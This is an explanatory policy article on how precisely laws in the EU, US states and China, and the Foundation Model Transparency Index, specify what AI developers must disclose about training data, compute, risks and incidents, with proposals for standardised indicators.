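# Measurable transparency requirements for foundation models: why government rules stay broad and how regulators could specify indicators

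## What makes a disclosure requirement measurable

Transparency requirements for foundation models oblige AI companies to disclose information about the models they build, such as the training data, the computing power used in training, the risks the company found and who uses the model. A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on broad data and that it or others can then adapt to many tasks, from drafting contracts to writing software. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. European Union law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for nearly the same thing. The AI Act's definition, which the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) quotes, depends on whether a model "displays significant generality". The organisation that builds a foundation model and makes it available is its developer ("provider" in EU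 law). A disclosure duty is any requirement, legal or voluntary, to give information about the model to the public, a regulator or business customers.

Different readers need different information from a disclosure. A bank that builds a chatbot on someone else's model needs to know what inputs the model accepts and where it fails. IBM sells to such firms, and in IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, the researcher Heiko Ludwig sums up its pitch as "Here is how the sausage is made". Novelists and newspapers want to know whether a developer trained on their work. EU developers must publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* lists copyright among the interests the summary serves. Researchers who see a high test score want to know whether the model was trained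 on the test questions, a problem known as train-test overlap. A regulator may have to judge a high-risk system that one company built on another company's model.

Most rules name a topic for disclosure without specifying in detail what developers must report. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) compared six government policies with the 100 items on which the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a university-led index, scores developers. They criticized the policies for a "lack of granularity" because they did not specify how precisely developers must report numbers, set standards for reporting test results, or account for the differences between text, images and sound. *Model Maps* (2026) makes a similar criticism of California's training-data law, AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data (data generated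 by a model) but not exactly where that data came from.

Granularity is how exactly a requirement fixes seven things:

- the item to report
- the unit
- the boundary, meaning what counts towards the figure
- the method of measurement
- the precision
- the timing
- the recipient

### Tightening one duty

Suppose a rule requires developers to "disclose the data used for training," and two developers, Alder and Birch, have done exactly the same thing. Each collected 40 trillion tokens of text from the web (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models process text). Each discarded most of it as junk and trained on the remaining 12 trillion tokens, plus 2 billion images. Some of the better text was used twice, so each model processed 15 trillion tokens in all. Because the facts are identical, any difference between honest reports comes from the rule.

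Suppose a rule requires developers only to disclose their training data. One developer, Alder, writes that it used "public and licensed sources", while another, Birch, posts a forty-page list of datasets, and both have complied. The rule should specify what to report, such as the size of the training data. But if Alder then answers "50 terabytes" and Birch "12 trillion tokens", nobody can compare the two without knowing how many bytes of text make a token. The rule should therefore also specify the units, with text measured in tokens and images counted separately.

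A rule also needs to set a boundary for what the figure includes, and omitting this probably does the most damage. Alder could report the 40 trillion tokens it collected, the 12 trillion it kept or the 15 trillion its model processed, and defend any of them as "the size of the data". The gap can be even larger in real disclosures. In the *IBM Transparency Report*, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published as part of the Index, IBM gives two figures for training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The final training run of one model, Granite 3.0 8B, took 5.66 × 10²³ FLOP. All the work on the Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, took 5.30 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about nine times as much. IBM could have given either figure if asked only "how much compute did you use?"

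The duty also has to specify how to count. Developers split text into tokens with different programs, called tokenizers, and Birch's might cut more finely and turn the same text into 14 trillion tokens, so the duty has to name one tokenizer. When a rule leaves such choices open, figures can be hard to compare. IBM's report puts English at 80% of the company's non-code data, but that is a share of documents, which IBM counted before it adjusted the mix for training. A developer that counted tokens after adjusting the mix could get a noticeably different share from the same collection. IBM explains its method, so a careful reader can at least see that its figure may not be comparable with another developer's.

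Precision matters because rounding can hide differences between developers. Rounded to one significant figure, dataset sizes of 12 trillion and 14 trillion both become 10 trillion, even though the second is a sixth larger. Rounding to two significant figures preserves the difference.

Timing matters because models change after release. If Alder reports on release day and Birch a year later, after another round of training, their figures describe models at different stages. A rule can set when the first report is due, when it must be updated and how long developers must keep earlier versions. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show that they meet the AI Act, sets all three. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories commit to completing their documentation by the time they put a model on the market, updating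 it when relevant facts change and keeping earlier versions for ten years.

The last part is the recipient tier, the group entitled to see a disclosure, which may be the public, business customers, vetted researchers or auditors, or the regulator. If Alder posts its figure online and Birch sends its figure to a regulator in confidence, only the regulator can compare them. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies the EU Code, sorts every item by recipient and varies the precision to match. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can request the size of the training data to two significant figures, national authorities can get it to one, and firms that build products on the model do not get it. The form has no public tier, though the Code encourages signatories to consider publishing. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that tracks what developers publish,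 argued in 2026 that private disclosures alone cannot produce the trust and accountability that public ones do.

With all seven parts in place, the duty reads something like this:

> On the day it releases a model, and again within 30 days of any further training, the developer publishes on its website the number of text tokens and the number of images it used to train the model. The developer counts data from every stage of training, and counts each text or image once, however often the model processed it. It excludes data it collected but discarded and data it used only for testing. It counts tokens with the regulator's reference tokenizer and gives both numbers to two significant figures.

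Alder and Birch must now both report 12 trillion tokens and 2.0 billion images. The requirement takes a paragraph instead of a line, and the regulator has to maintain a reference tokenizer.

Even a precise figure for the size of Alder's dataset would not tell a novelist whether Alder trained on her book. This is a specification gap between the stated aim of a disclosure duty and the information that would serve it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matches each aim to the least disclosure that would serve it. For assurance about copyright, it identifies "membership access", a way to submit a particular work and learn whether it was used in training.

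### The anatomy of an indicator

An indicator is one defined item of information, together with a rule for deciding whether a developer has disclosed it adequately. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, give each of their 100 indicators four parts: a name, a brief definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a sufficient disclosure. The indicator closest to the Alder and Birch duty looks like this:

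| Part | Content for this indicator |
|---|---|
| Name | Data size |
| Definition | Whether the developer discloses the size of the data it used to build the model |
| Notes | Appropriate units, such as bytes, words, tokens or images; a separate figure for each modality (text, images, audio); one significant figure; training data only, without data that the developer acquired but did not use or used for evaluation |
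| Example | 3 × 10¹² tokens of text, 1 × 10⁶ images and 5 × 10⁵ hours of audio |

The definition alone is hardly more measurable than the bare duty. The notes make it measurable, and they have improved between editions. In the previous edition, used in Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), the same indicator had no sentence about unused data, so it was unclear whether IBM's answer of 2.5 trillion tokens included such data. Notes can also prevent evasive answers. Under the 2023 wording on data sources, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Responsible AI resources*, "sourced from the Internet" is not a sufficient answer.

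Even the current version is imprecise on some of the seven parts. Under "appropriate units", Alder could answer in bytes and Birch in tokens, and both would earn the point. The notes don't specify a tokenizer or whether text that a model processes twice counts twice. The compute indicator is stricter on method because it requires developers to describe how they measured compute. IBM described multiplying a measured 6.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per chip-hour by 832,102 chip-hours to get 5.66 × 10²³ FLOP.

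This looseness partly reflects the Index's purpose, which is to score whether a developer has disclosed enough, with one point or none. For that, a rule only needs to be clear enough for two people to apply it the same way, and the Index's rules mostly are. In 2025, two members of the Index team independently scored each of 1,300 developer-indicator pairs, and Wan and colleagues report that they agreed on 89.4% of them. The scorers already knew what the notes meant, so a regulator's staff might agree less often at first. Developers can also earn some points by explaining why they withheld information. IBM earned the point for disclosing what it pays its licensed data sources even though, for one of the four, it said only that its contract forbids disclosure. A regulator that wants comparable figures would have to write more precise notes.

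### More topics, more precision, more truth

People who call for "more transparency" can mean different improvements. One is to make a rule cover more topics. When Bommasani and colleagues compared the two, the EU AI Act, which was not yet in force, overlapped with 30 of the 100 indicators and the 2023 US executive order on AI with five. The Act was broader, but a law could address all 100 indicators and leave every one as vague as "disclose the data used for training". Another improvement is to define the topics a rule already covers more precisely, as in the Alder and Birch exercise.

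Neither change ensures that an answer is true. Alder could train on 20 trillion tokens, report 12 trillion in the correct unit to two significant figures, and still meet the form's requirements. American food labels, the standard cautionary example, have a fixed format. Yet Shen and colleagues recount that the US Food and Drug Administration took random samples in 1994 and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Catching false answers requires verification, which means checking a disclosure against evidence that does not depend on the developer's word. Such evidence is scarce for training data. A model can memorise a text and never reproduce it, so an outsider who can only question the finished model learns little about what it was trained on.

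Precision makes it possible to check whether a disclosure is true, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Someone with access to the records could refute a figure such as "12 trillion tokens," but "public and licensed sources" is too vague for any auditor to show that it is false.

### Open models and transparent developers

Openness and transparency are different. An open-weight model has publicly released weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model. Transparency concerns the information a developer releases. The weights show the model's size and architecture, but not where the data came from, what the developer paid the people who labelled it or which risks the developer tested for.

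In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five developers of open-weight models scored higher on average for transparency than the other eight. But the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba release their weights and scored only 32 and 26 out of 100, while Writer, which does not release its weights, came second with 72. Whether a model is open also matters legally, because the EU Code's documentation measures exempt many models under free and open-source licences unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful models.

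### Four positions

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that current disclosure requirements are broad, but they disagree about whether that is a fault and what to do about it.

Bommasani and colleagues want the rules to include a uniform list of indicators chosen by someone other than the developers. Their cautionary example is social media, where platforms decided what went into their own transparency reports and could report only what flattered them.

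Another approach is to set a broad duty in law and add the detail later through codes, templates and standards, which are easier to revise than a statute. The EU did this by putting a general duty to document the model in the Act and the important figures in a form attached to the Code.

A third view is that detailed disclosure does harm and that rules should limit it. Developers who withhold information say that it is costly to produce, may invite lawsuits and helps competitors. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training data or size, citing competition and safety.

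The fourth is to decide first what a disclosure is for and how it will be verified. Shen and colleagues argue that a disclosure requirement should start from what a particular reader needs to do with the information, and that a disclosure nobody can check or enforce is symbolic, even if the form is detailed.

One person can hold several of these views. Rishi Bommasani, for example, leads the Index, helped write the EU Code and co-wrote the paper by Shen and colleagues. Much of the disagreement is about two questions of fact: whether different developers can measure the same quantity and get comparable answers, and whether prescribed formats have made disclosures more useful where governments have tried them.

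## What current rules ask developers to disclose, and how precisely

The main disclosure laws for foundation models come from the European Union, three American states and China. The EU's AI Act covers most companies that offer a general-purpose model in Europe. California's AB 2013 covers training data, and its SB 53 covers the catastrophic risks of "frontier" models, the ones trained with the most computing power. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 resemble SB 53 and take effect at the start of 2027. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to chatbots and other services that companies offer to the Chinese public.

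| Law | Who must disclose | What | To whom | Parts of granularity the text fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 with Annexes XI and XII | Developers of general-purpose models, with fewer duties for open-source ones | Model documentation, including data, compute and energy; a summary of training content | AI Office and national authorities on request; business customers; the public (summary only) | Item, recipient; timing in part |
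| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Item, recipient |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework; a report on each new model; critical safety incidents | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services (incidents and risks from internal use) | Item, timing, recipient; boundary for incidents |
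| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Summary of training datasets | The public | Item, timing, recipient; precision, but loosely |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework; critical safety incidents | The public; the state | Item, timing, recipient |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar disclosures, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 | The public; the state | Item, timing, recipient |
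| China's Interim Measures | Companies that offer generative AI services to the public | Algorithm filing and security assessment; details of training data on inspection; intended users and uses | Regulators; the public (intended users and uses) | Item, recipient; timing of the filing |

All of these laws specify what developers must disclose and to whom, and most set a deadline. They mostly leave open the unit, boundary, method and precision, and Alder's and Birch's answers differed on these points.

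### The EU's long list

Article 53 of the AI Act, as it stood in July 2026, sets four duties for developers (European Commission, *Article 53*). They must keep technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request, provide documentation to firms that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. The exemption for open-source models covers only the first two duties, so their developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary.

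Annex XI (reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex XI*) lists what developers must document for regulators. Its list is the most quantitative in any of these laws. Developers must state the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), the number of data points, the training time, the compute and the "known or estimated energy consumption".

Most of these numbers are loosely defined. The annex mentions floating-point operations only as an example of how to express compute, so a developer could probably answer in chip-hours. It also doesn't specify whether experiments and failed runs count, a choice that made a ninefold difference for IBM's Granite 3.0 models. "Data points" could be tokens, documents or images. The number of parameters is ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3, for example,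 has 671 billion parameters in total and uses 37 billion per token. The whole list applies only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", which gives developers some room to argue about how much detail they must provide.

The Act's drafters anticipated part of this problem. Article 53(5) empowers the Commission to set "measurement and calculation methodologies" that make documentation comparable and verifiable, and it specifically mentions compute and energy. The Commission has started on energy by asking developers, deployers and suppliers how to measure energy use in training and operation. Their answers will feed into a measurement framework for the Act, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. Article 53(5) does not specifically mention the number of data points, though the form attached to the voluntary Code of Practice covers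 it in part.

Developers must give business customers a different list of information. Under the European Commission's *Annex XII*, a bank that builds a chatbot on Birch's model would learn the architecture and parameter count, the licence, the relevant software versions and the maximum size of an input. It would also learn the type and provenance of the training data, but not its size, and nothing about compute or energy. Those omissions probably don't matter much to a bank, but the lack of any item for test results is a bigger one. The duty is vaguest about where the model fails, which is what the bank most needs to know. Article 53 requires the information to give customers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, but the annex specifies no figure or test for meeting that aim.

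Developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, must disclose more. Annex XI requires them to describe their evaluations in detail, including the criteria, metrics and results. Article 55 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*) requires them to test their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but it sets no deadline in days. The testing requirement also depends on standardised protocols, which are still immature for many of the risks in question. Neither provision requires developers to make this information public.

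### American states: exact about coverage and deadlines

SB 53 defines training compute precisely but doesn't require developers to disclose it, even though they have to calculate it to find out whether the law applies. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Under the statute, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. IBM's Granite 3.0 8B used less than 1% of the threshold.

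A developer must publish a report with each new frontier model that gives seven basic fields: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under their safety frameworks.

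How much developers must disclose depends heavily on the word "summaries". Suppose Alder's testers spend a month trying to get help with a biological weapon from a version of the model without safeguards, while Birch's spend an afternoon trying the same with the finished product. Both companies could report that they assessed the risk and found it low, and neither would have to say how many attempts the testers made or whether the safeguards were on. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, so an outright lie is punishable. But a summary that omits these details is not a lie, and a reader would have trouble telling Alder's result from Birch's.

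The rules for the safety framework, a published account of how the developer assesses and manages severe risks, give the developer even more discretion. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. One is the thresholds, set by the developer itself, at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Another is how it decides that a modified model is different enough to need a new report. The law requires that report at or before release, but the developer helps decide which modifications require one. The largest developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses.

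SB 53 is much more exact about accidents. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident, requires four fields in the report, and gives developers 15 days from discovery to file it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. Large developers will need one every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Audits may eventually make disclosures more precise than extra fields would, because an auditor has to decide what counts as keeping each promise.

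SB 53's requirements are loose, although the law's own findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Politics explains much of this gap. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A September 2025 committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes SB 53, its successor, as "much narrower" and its approach as "very light-touch". According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments also replaced the planned public disclosure of assessments of risk from internal use with confidential summaries for the state.

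This pattern extends beyond California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU Act and industry frameworks up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". Laws that mirror industry practice are vague too, because companies wrote their voluntary frameworks without common units or tests.

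AB 2013 instead requires disclosures about training data, and it covers many more companies because it has no compute or revenue threshold. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. According to the summary of existing law in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the first disclosures were due by 1 January 2026, and new ones are due each time a developer offers Californians another system or a substantial modification. Section 3111 of California's Civil Code, which contains the duty, requires a "high-level summary" with twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information, and when the developer collected the data.

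AB 2013 is a rare law that addresses precision, but it requires very little. Most of its twelve disclosures call for a description, a date or a yes or no. The exception is the number of data points, which developers may give "in general ranges", with estimates for datasets that keep growing. Alder could probably comply by writing "more than a trillion".

### Filings and inspections in China

China splits its rules among several instruments. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) lists three that matter here: provisions on recommendation algorithms, provisions on "deep synthesis" (synthetic media such as deepfakes) and the Interim Measures on generative AI. The duties fall on the service provider, which may not have developed the underlying model.

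Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The provisions on recommendation algorithms give it ten working days from launch to file. When regulators inspect a service, Article 19 requires the company to explain the source, scale, type and labelling rules of its training data and how its algorithm works. Article 10 requires less disclosure to the public, covering the service's intended users, settings and uses.

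China's statutes are no more precise than Western ones, but the technical documents beneath them can be. In *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, issued in 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee tells companies to draw at least 1,000 test questions at random from a question bank and check that at least 90% of the model's answers are acceptable. This sets a sample size and a pass mark, which is more than SB 53 does for any test of catastrophic risk. But companies' pass rates are hard to compare because each company builds its own question bank.

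### A count from 2024

Bommasani and colleagues compared six policies as they stood in February 2024. They tagged every disclosure requirement and recorded which of the Index's indicators it matched. They grouped the matches into upstream indicators (the data, labour and compute that go into a model), indicators about the model itself, and downstream indicators about its use and effects.

| Policy | Upstream | Model | Downstream | Total |
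|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 9 | 13 | 8 | 30 |
| US Foundation Model Transparency Act (a bill) | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
| G7 code of conduct | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Canada's code of conduct | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| White House voluntary commitments | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| US executive order on AI | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The paper's text gives an average of 10 indicators per policy, but the totals in its table average 13.8. Of the 100 indicators, 43 appeared in at least one of the six policies.

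Three of the six policies required nothing about data, labour or compute, and none covered the people who label training data. Of the 20 matches on upstream items, 19 came from the AI Act and the Foundation Model Transparency Act. Congress did not pass the latter, which would have left the details to the Federal Trade Commission. The most common items, each in five policies, were descriptions of the model's limitations and of the measures taken against risks, and an evaluation of intentional harm. Another 12 items, such as energy use and the length of the development period, appeared only in the AI Act.

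The low overlap is better evidence of narrow coverage than of the lack of granularity that Bommasani and colleagues criticize. A policy counted as matching an indicator if it required disclosure on the same subject, however vaguely, so the AI Act matched on energy use without specifying how to measure it. The paper's stronger evidence of vagueness comes from the items that the policies and the Index share. Governments mostly asked for descriptions of capabilities, limitations and risks, while the Index also includes demonstrations and test results that a reader can examine.

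This count is now out of date. The researchers coded the AI Act from the text negotiators had agreed, before its official publication. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). The four American state laws came later, and China's Interim Measures were not among the six, though they were already in force.

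In a more recent comparison, Prabhakar and colleagues propose scoring each jurisdiction's official documents as a whole, because later rules may determine how a statute operates and voluntary guidance is sometimes more detailed than binding law. Their point applies most to the EU, where an official template governs the public summary of training content, and to China, which has technical standards. It applies less to SB 53, which does not require any agency to write measurement rules for the public reports. In another recent comparison, Kyrychenko and colleagues analysed more than 40 regulatory documents and found detailed requirements for the structure of risk assessments but too little guidance on how to carry them out.

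### Three sets of priorities

Much of Article 53 of the EU AI Act serves copyright holders and firms that build on a model. Copyright holders get a public summary of the training content and a copyright policy, and the firms get documentation to help them meet their own legal duties. American state laws on frontier models focus on disasters. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. China's rules focus mainly on what models generate. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or undermines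 national unity.

These aims lead to different questions about training data. A novelist in France needs to know which websites Alder copied and whether it respected her publisher's opt-out. A Chinese inspector wants to know whether the data contain banned material and what the labellers learned to mark as acceptable. SB 53 does not require disclosure of training data.

Definitions of a reportable incident also differ. Suppose a hiring tool built on Birch's model rejects thousands of applicants because of their ethnicity. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so if the model poses systemic risk, Birch may have to report this to the AI Office. It would not be a critical safety incident in California, where the definition centres on death, injury, catastrophic harm and deception by the model. A single international incident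 form would need either a definition broad enough to cover both or two sets of fields.

Different aims can't explain all of the vagueness, though. The AI Act, AB 2013 and China's Interim Measures all require developers or service providers to give the size of their training data, but none of the three states a unit. European and Californian law use the same phrase, "number of data points". A shared definition, such as tokens for text and a separate count for images, would be compatible with the aims of all three, and lawmakers could adopt it without agreeing on anything else.

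The items that the laws share tend to be ones developers were already publishing. Four of the seven basic fields in SB 53 have close counterparts in Annex XI: the release date, the types of output, the intended uses and the restrictions on use. All four are common in model cards, the short information sheets that companies release with their models, and SB 53 lets developers comply by putting the information there. These items are easy to state consistently and reveal little to competitors. Compute and energy use, which are harder to measure and more sensitive, appear only in the documentation that the EU requires for regulators.

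### The push for one federal standard

The United States has no general federal law that requires developers to disclose information about foundation models. The main dispute in Washington is over pre-emption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

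Proposals in 2026 have paired pre-emption of state laws with federal duties. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws for three years. AB 2013 would be among them, while the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said more cautiously that the language "could" pre-empt the three frontier laws. The draft would also codify the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies the rules for frontier models as the most important part for many developers.

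If Roll Call's reading is right, the draft would continue the states' disclosure duties about severe risk in a federal form, which Congress could make more or less exact, but would suspend California's duty about training data for three years. Novelists and newspapers would lose the only American law in this group that serves them, while the EU requires a similar summary of training data.

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, split evenly between the two parties, introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill. Their press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), presents it as a national framework. The bill's full name includes "National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting". Senators were drafting a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*,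 relayed a Reuters report that the Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

None of this became law before the November elections. By mid-September, almost no chance of action remained, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*. Unpassed bills lapse when Congress's term ends in early January, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect the patchwork of state laws to survive, but they think Democratic control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

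SB 53 lets California coordinate with federal regulators without federal law pre-empting its own. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares that it will follow the federal rule, and does so, also meets the state's incident-reporting requirement. If it fails to follow the federal rule, it violates SB 53. The arrangement covers only incident reports, so the developer would still have to publish its safety framework and model reports under state law.

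## The case for writing standard indicators into the rules

When a law leaves the unit, boundary, method and precision open, a developer can usually find a defensible method that makes it look good, and different developers will find different methods. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want someone other than the developers to choose the indicators.

Suppose a rule on misuse requires developers to "report violations of their usage policies". Two developers, Alder and Birch, have the same number of users, who behave in the same way. Alder runs sensitive filters over every conversation and reports 50,000 violations in a month. Birch checks less thoroughly and reports 5,000. Both figures are honest, but Birch looks ten times safer because it caught fewer violations. Bommasani and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from social media companies, which have people review a random sample of posts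 to estimate how much of all activity breaks the rules. If the law specified that method, Alder and Birch would report roughly the same rate. Readers could also see how much each company's filters miss, which neither company has much reason to volunteer.

Test scores have the same problem. Google published Gemini's score on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, beside GPT-4's. Gemini's score came from a method that had the model reason step by step, while GPT-4's came from a simpler prompt with five worked examples. The choice of software for running the test can also change which model ranks first. A duty to "disclose evaluation results" would allow these differences in method and software.

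Vague promises are also easy to postpone. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke in favor of openness in September 2026. She asks AI companies to start by disclosing one defined number they already know, the compute used to train each model.

### The precedent of social media

Bommasani and colleagues base much of their case on social media and internet companies, which wrote their own transparency reports for more than a decade. Google began in 2010 with a count of more than 1,200 government requests, from 36 jurisdictions, to remove content or hand over information. Brazil had made 398 requests, covering over 19,000 items, and Google had complied with 68 of them.

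Other companies followed, many of them after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. The digital rights group Access Now counted six companies with such reports in 2012, more than 60 in 2015 and 88 by 2021. Etsy, the online marketplace, extended the practice in 2015 by reporting how it enforced its own rules. Outside pressure also improved the reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, scored companies on privacy and free speech, and Apple and WordPress publicised their good results. Twitter revised its reports to follow a toolkit that two research organisations wrote.

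Voluntary reporting did achieve something, but the companies controlled what they reported, and few gave outsiders enough access to check it. They could also stop reporting, and new voluntary reporting by the major platforms has declined steeply since 2021. By early 2024, X, formerly Twitter, was no longer updating its transparency pages. The EU's Digital Services Act now prescribes what large platforms must report.

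Bommasani and colleagues draw six design principles from this history:

| Principle | What it requires | Lesson from social media |
|---|---|---|
| Centralisation | All the information in one predictable place | Platforms did this well, with a single report and web page |
| Structure | Sections that answer specific questions | Most reports had the same four: government requests for user data, government takedown requests, intellectual property, and enforcement of the platform's own rules |
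| Context | Enough explanation to interpret each figure | Some companies explained their terms, such as what they meant by a "user" |
| Independent specification | Someone other than the company chooses the contents | Platforms could report only on matters that favoured them |
| Standardisation | The same indicators, in the same form, from every company | Reports differed too much for readers to compare or combine them |
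| Stated methods | An account of how the company calculated each figure | Platforms often did not explain, for example, how they avoided counting one person twice |

A company can centralise, structure and explain its report on its own, but standardisation requires its competitors to use the same standard, and independent specification requires someone else to decide what the report must contain. If these two principles matter, someone outside the company has to act, which is probably the best argument for putting indicators into the rules.

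AI developers do not yet even gather their disclosures in one place. In 2025 six companies did not write reports for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so Wan and colleagues searched for the information themselves and had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed on eight. If specialists overlook published information on more than a tenth of the indicators, a journalist or a small business customer will probably do worse.

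Existing documentation for AI models also shows that open-ended forms achieve little. Model cards contain broad questions, and developers choose which to answer. Meta's card for Llama 2 has most of the headings originally proposed for model cards, but it leaves several of the detailed questions under them unanswered.

Bommasani and colleagues would replace this with a regular report based on the Index's indicators. The developer would post it on its own website and, ideally, wherever else people can get the model, and governments could collect the reports in one database. A developer that withheld information would keep the field for it, mark it as unavailable and, where possible, explain why. Readers could then see the gaps, which are easy to miss in a report whose structure the company chose.

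They also expect a standard report to save money for developers that answer to several governments. These savings depend on the governments accepting the same report. They do not analyze the cost of producing one, though they acknowledge that social media companies found reporting expensive.

### Rewriting the questions

The Index is the closest thing to a trial of this proposal, since its team has asked the industry a common list of questions three times. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators. For 2025 the team kept only nine unchanged, adapted others into 36 revised indicators and wrote 55 new ones. Some of the new indicators cover subjects that had become more important, such as synthetic data and protocols for AI agents. The team wrote others after finding that a question did not work.

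The question about capabilities was one of these. A developer could earn the old point with "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", and some answers were as useless as "text generation". The developer must now list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves. IBM listed instruction following, reasoning, code, maths and safety, and seven of the 13 companies gave an adequate list. The new version is better because a company knows what it trained a model to do, whereas a list of everything the model can do has no natural end.

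Earlier editions had no clear standard for when outsiders could reproduce a test result. The 2025 edition requires open-source code and the prompts. This standard distinguishes companies that would be rated the same under a looser rule. Of the 13 companies, 12 published results on their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM gave outsiders the means to repeat the tests.

The Index team made some of its requests more realistic by narrowing them. Companies had disclosed nothing when the team asked about every source of data, so it now asks for the five largest sources by volume within each category, such as public datasets or licensed data. IBM's five public sources were two large collections of web text, two of computer code and the pages it had crawled itself. This helps a researcher who wants to know what a model mostly learned from, but it is little use to a novelist, whose publisher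 is unlikely to be among any company's five largest sources. A regulator would also have to specify how to measure volume, which the Index team treated leniently. Most companies failed to answer even the narrower question, and only IBM named its licensed sources.

The last of these changes deals with facts that a developer doesn't have. A company that rents chips from a cloud provider may not know how much electricity those chips used. It can now earn the point by saying what information it lacks and naming the party it depends on. A regulator could use that answer to identify whom to ask next. The risk is that developers could avoid disclosing inconvenient figures by leaving them with their suppliers.

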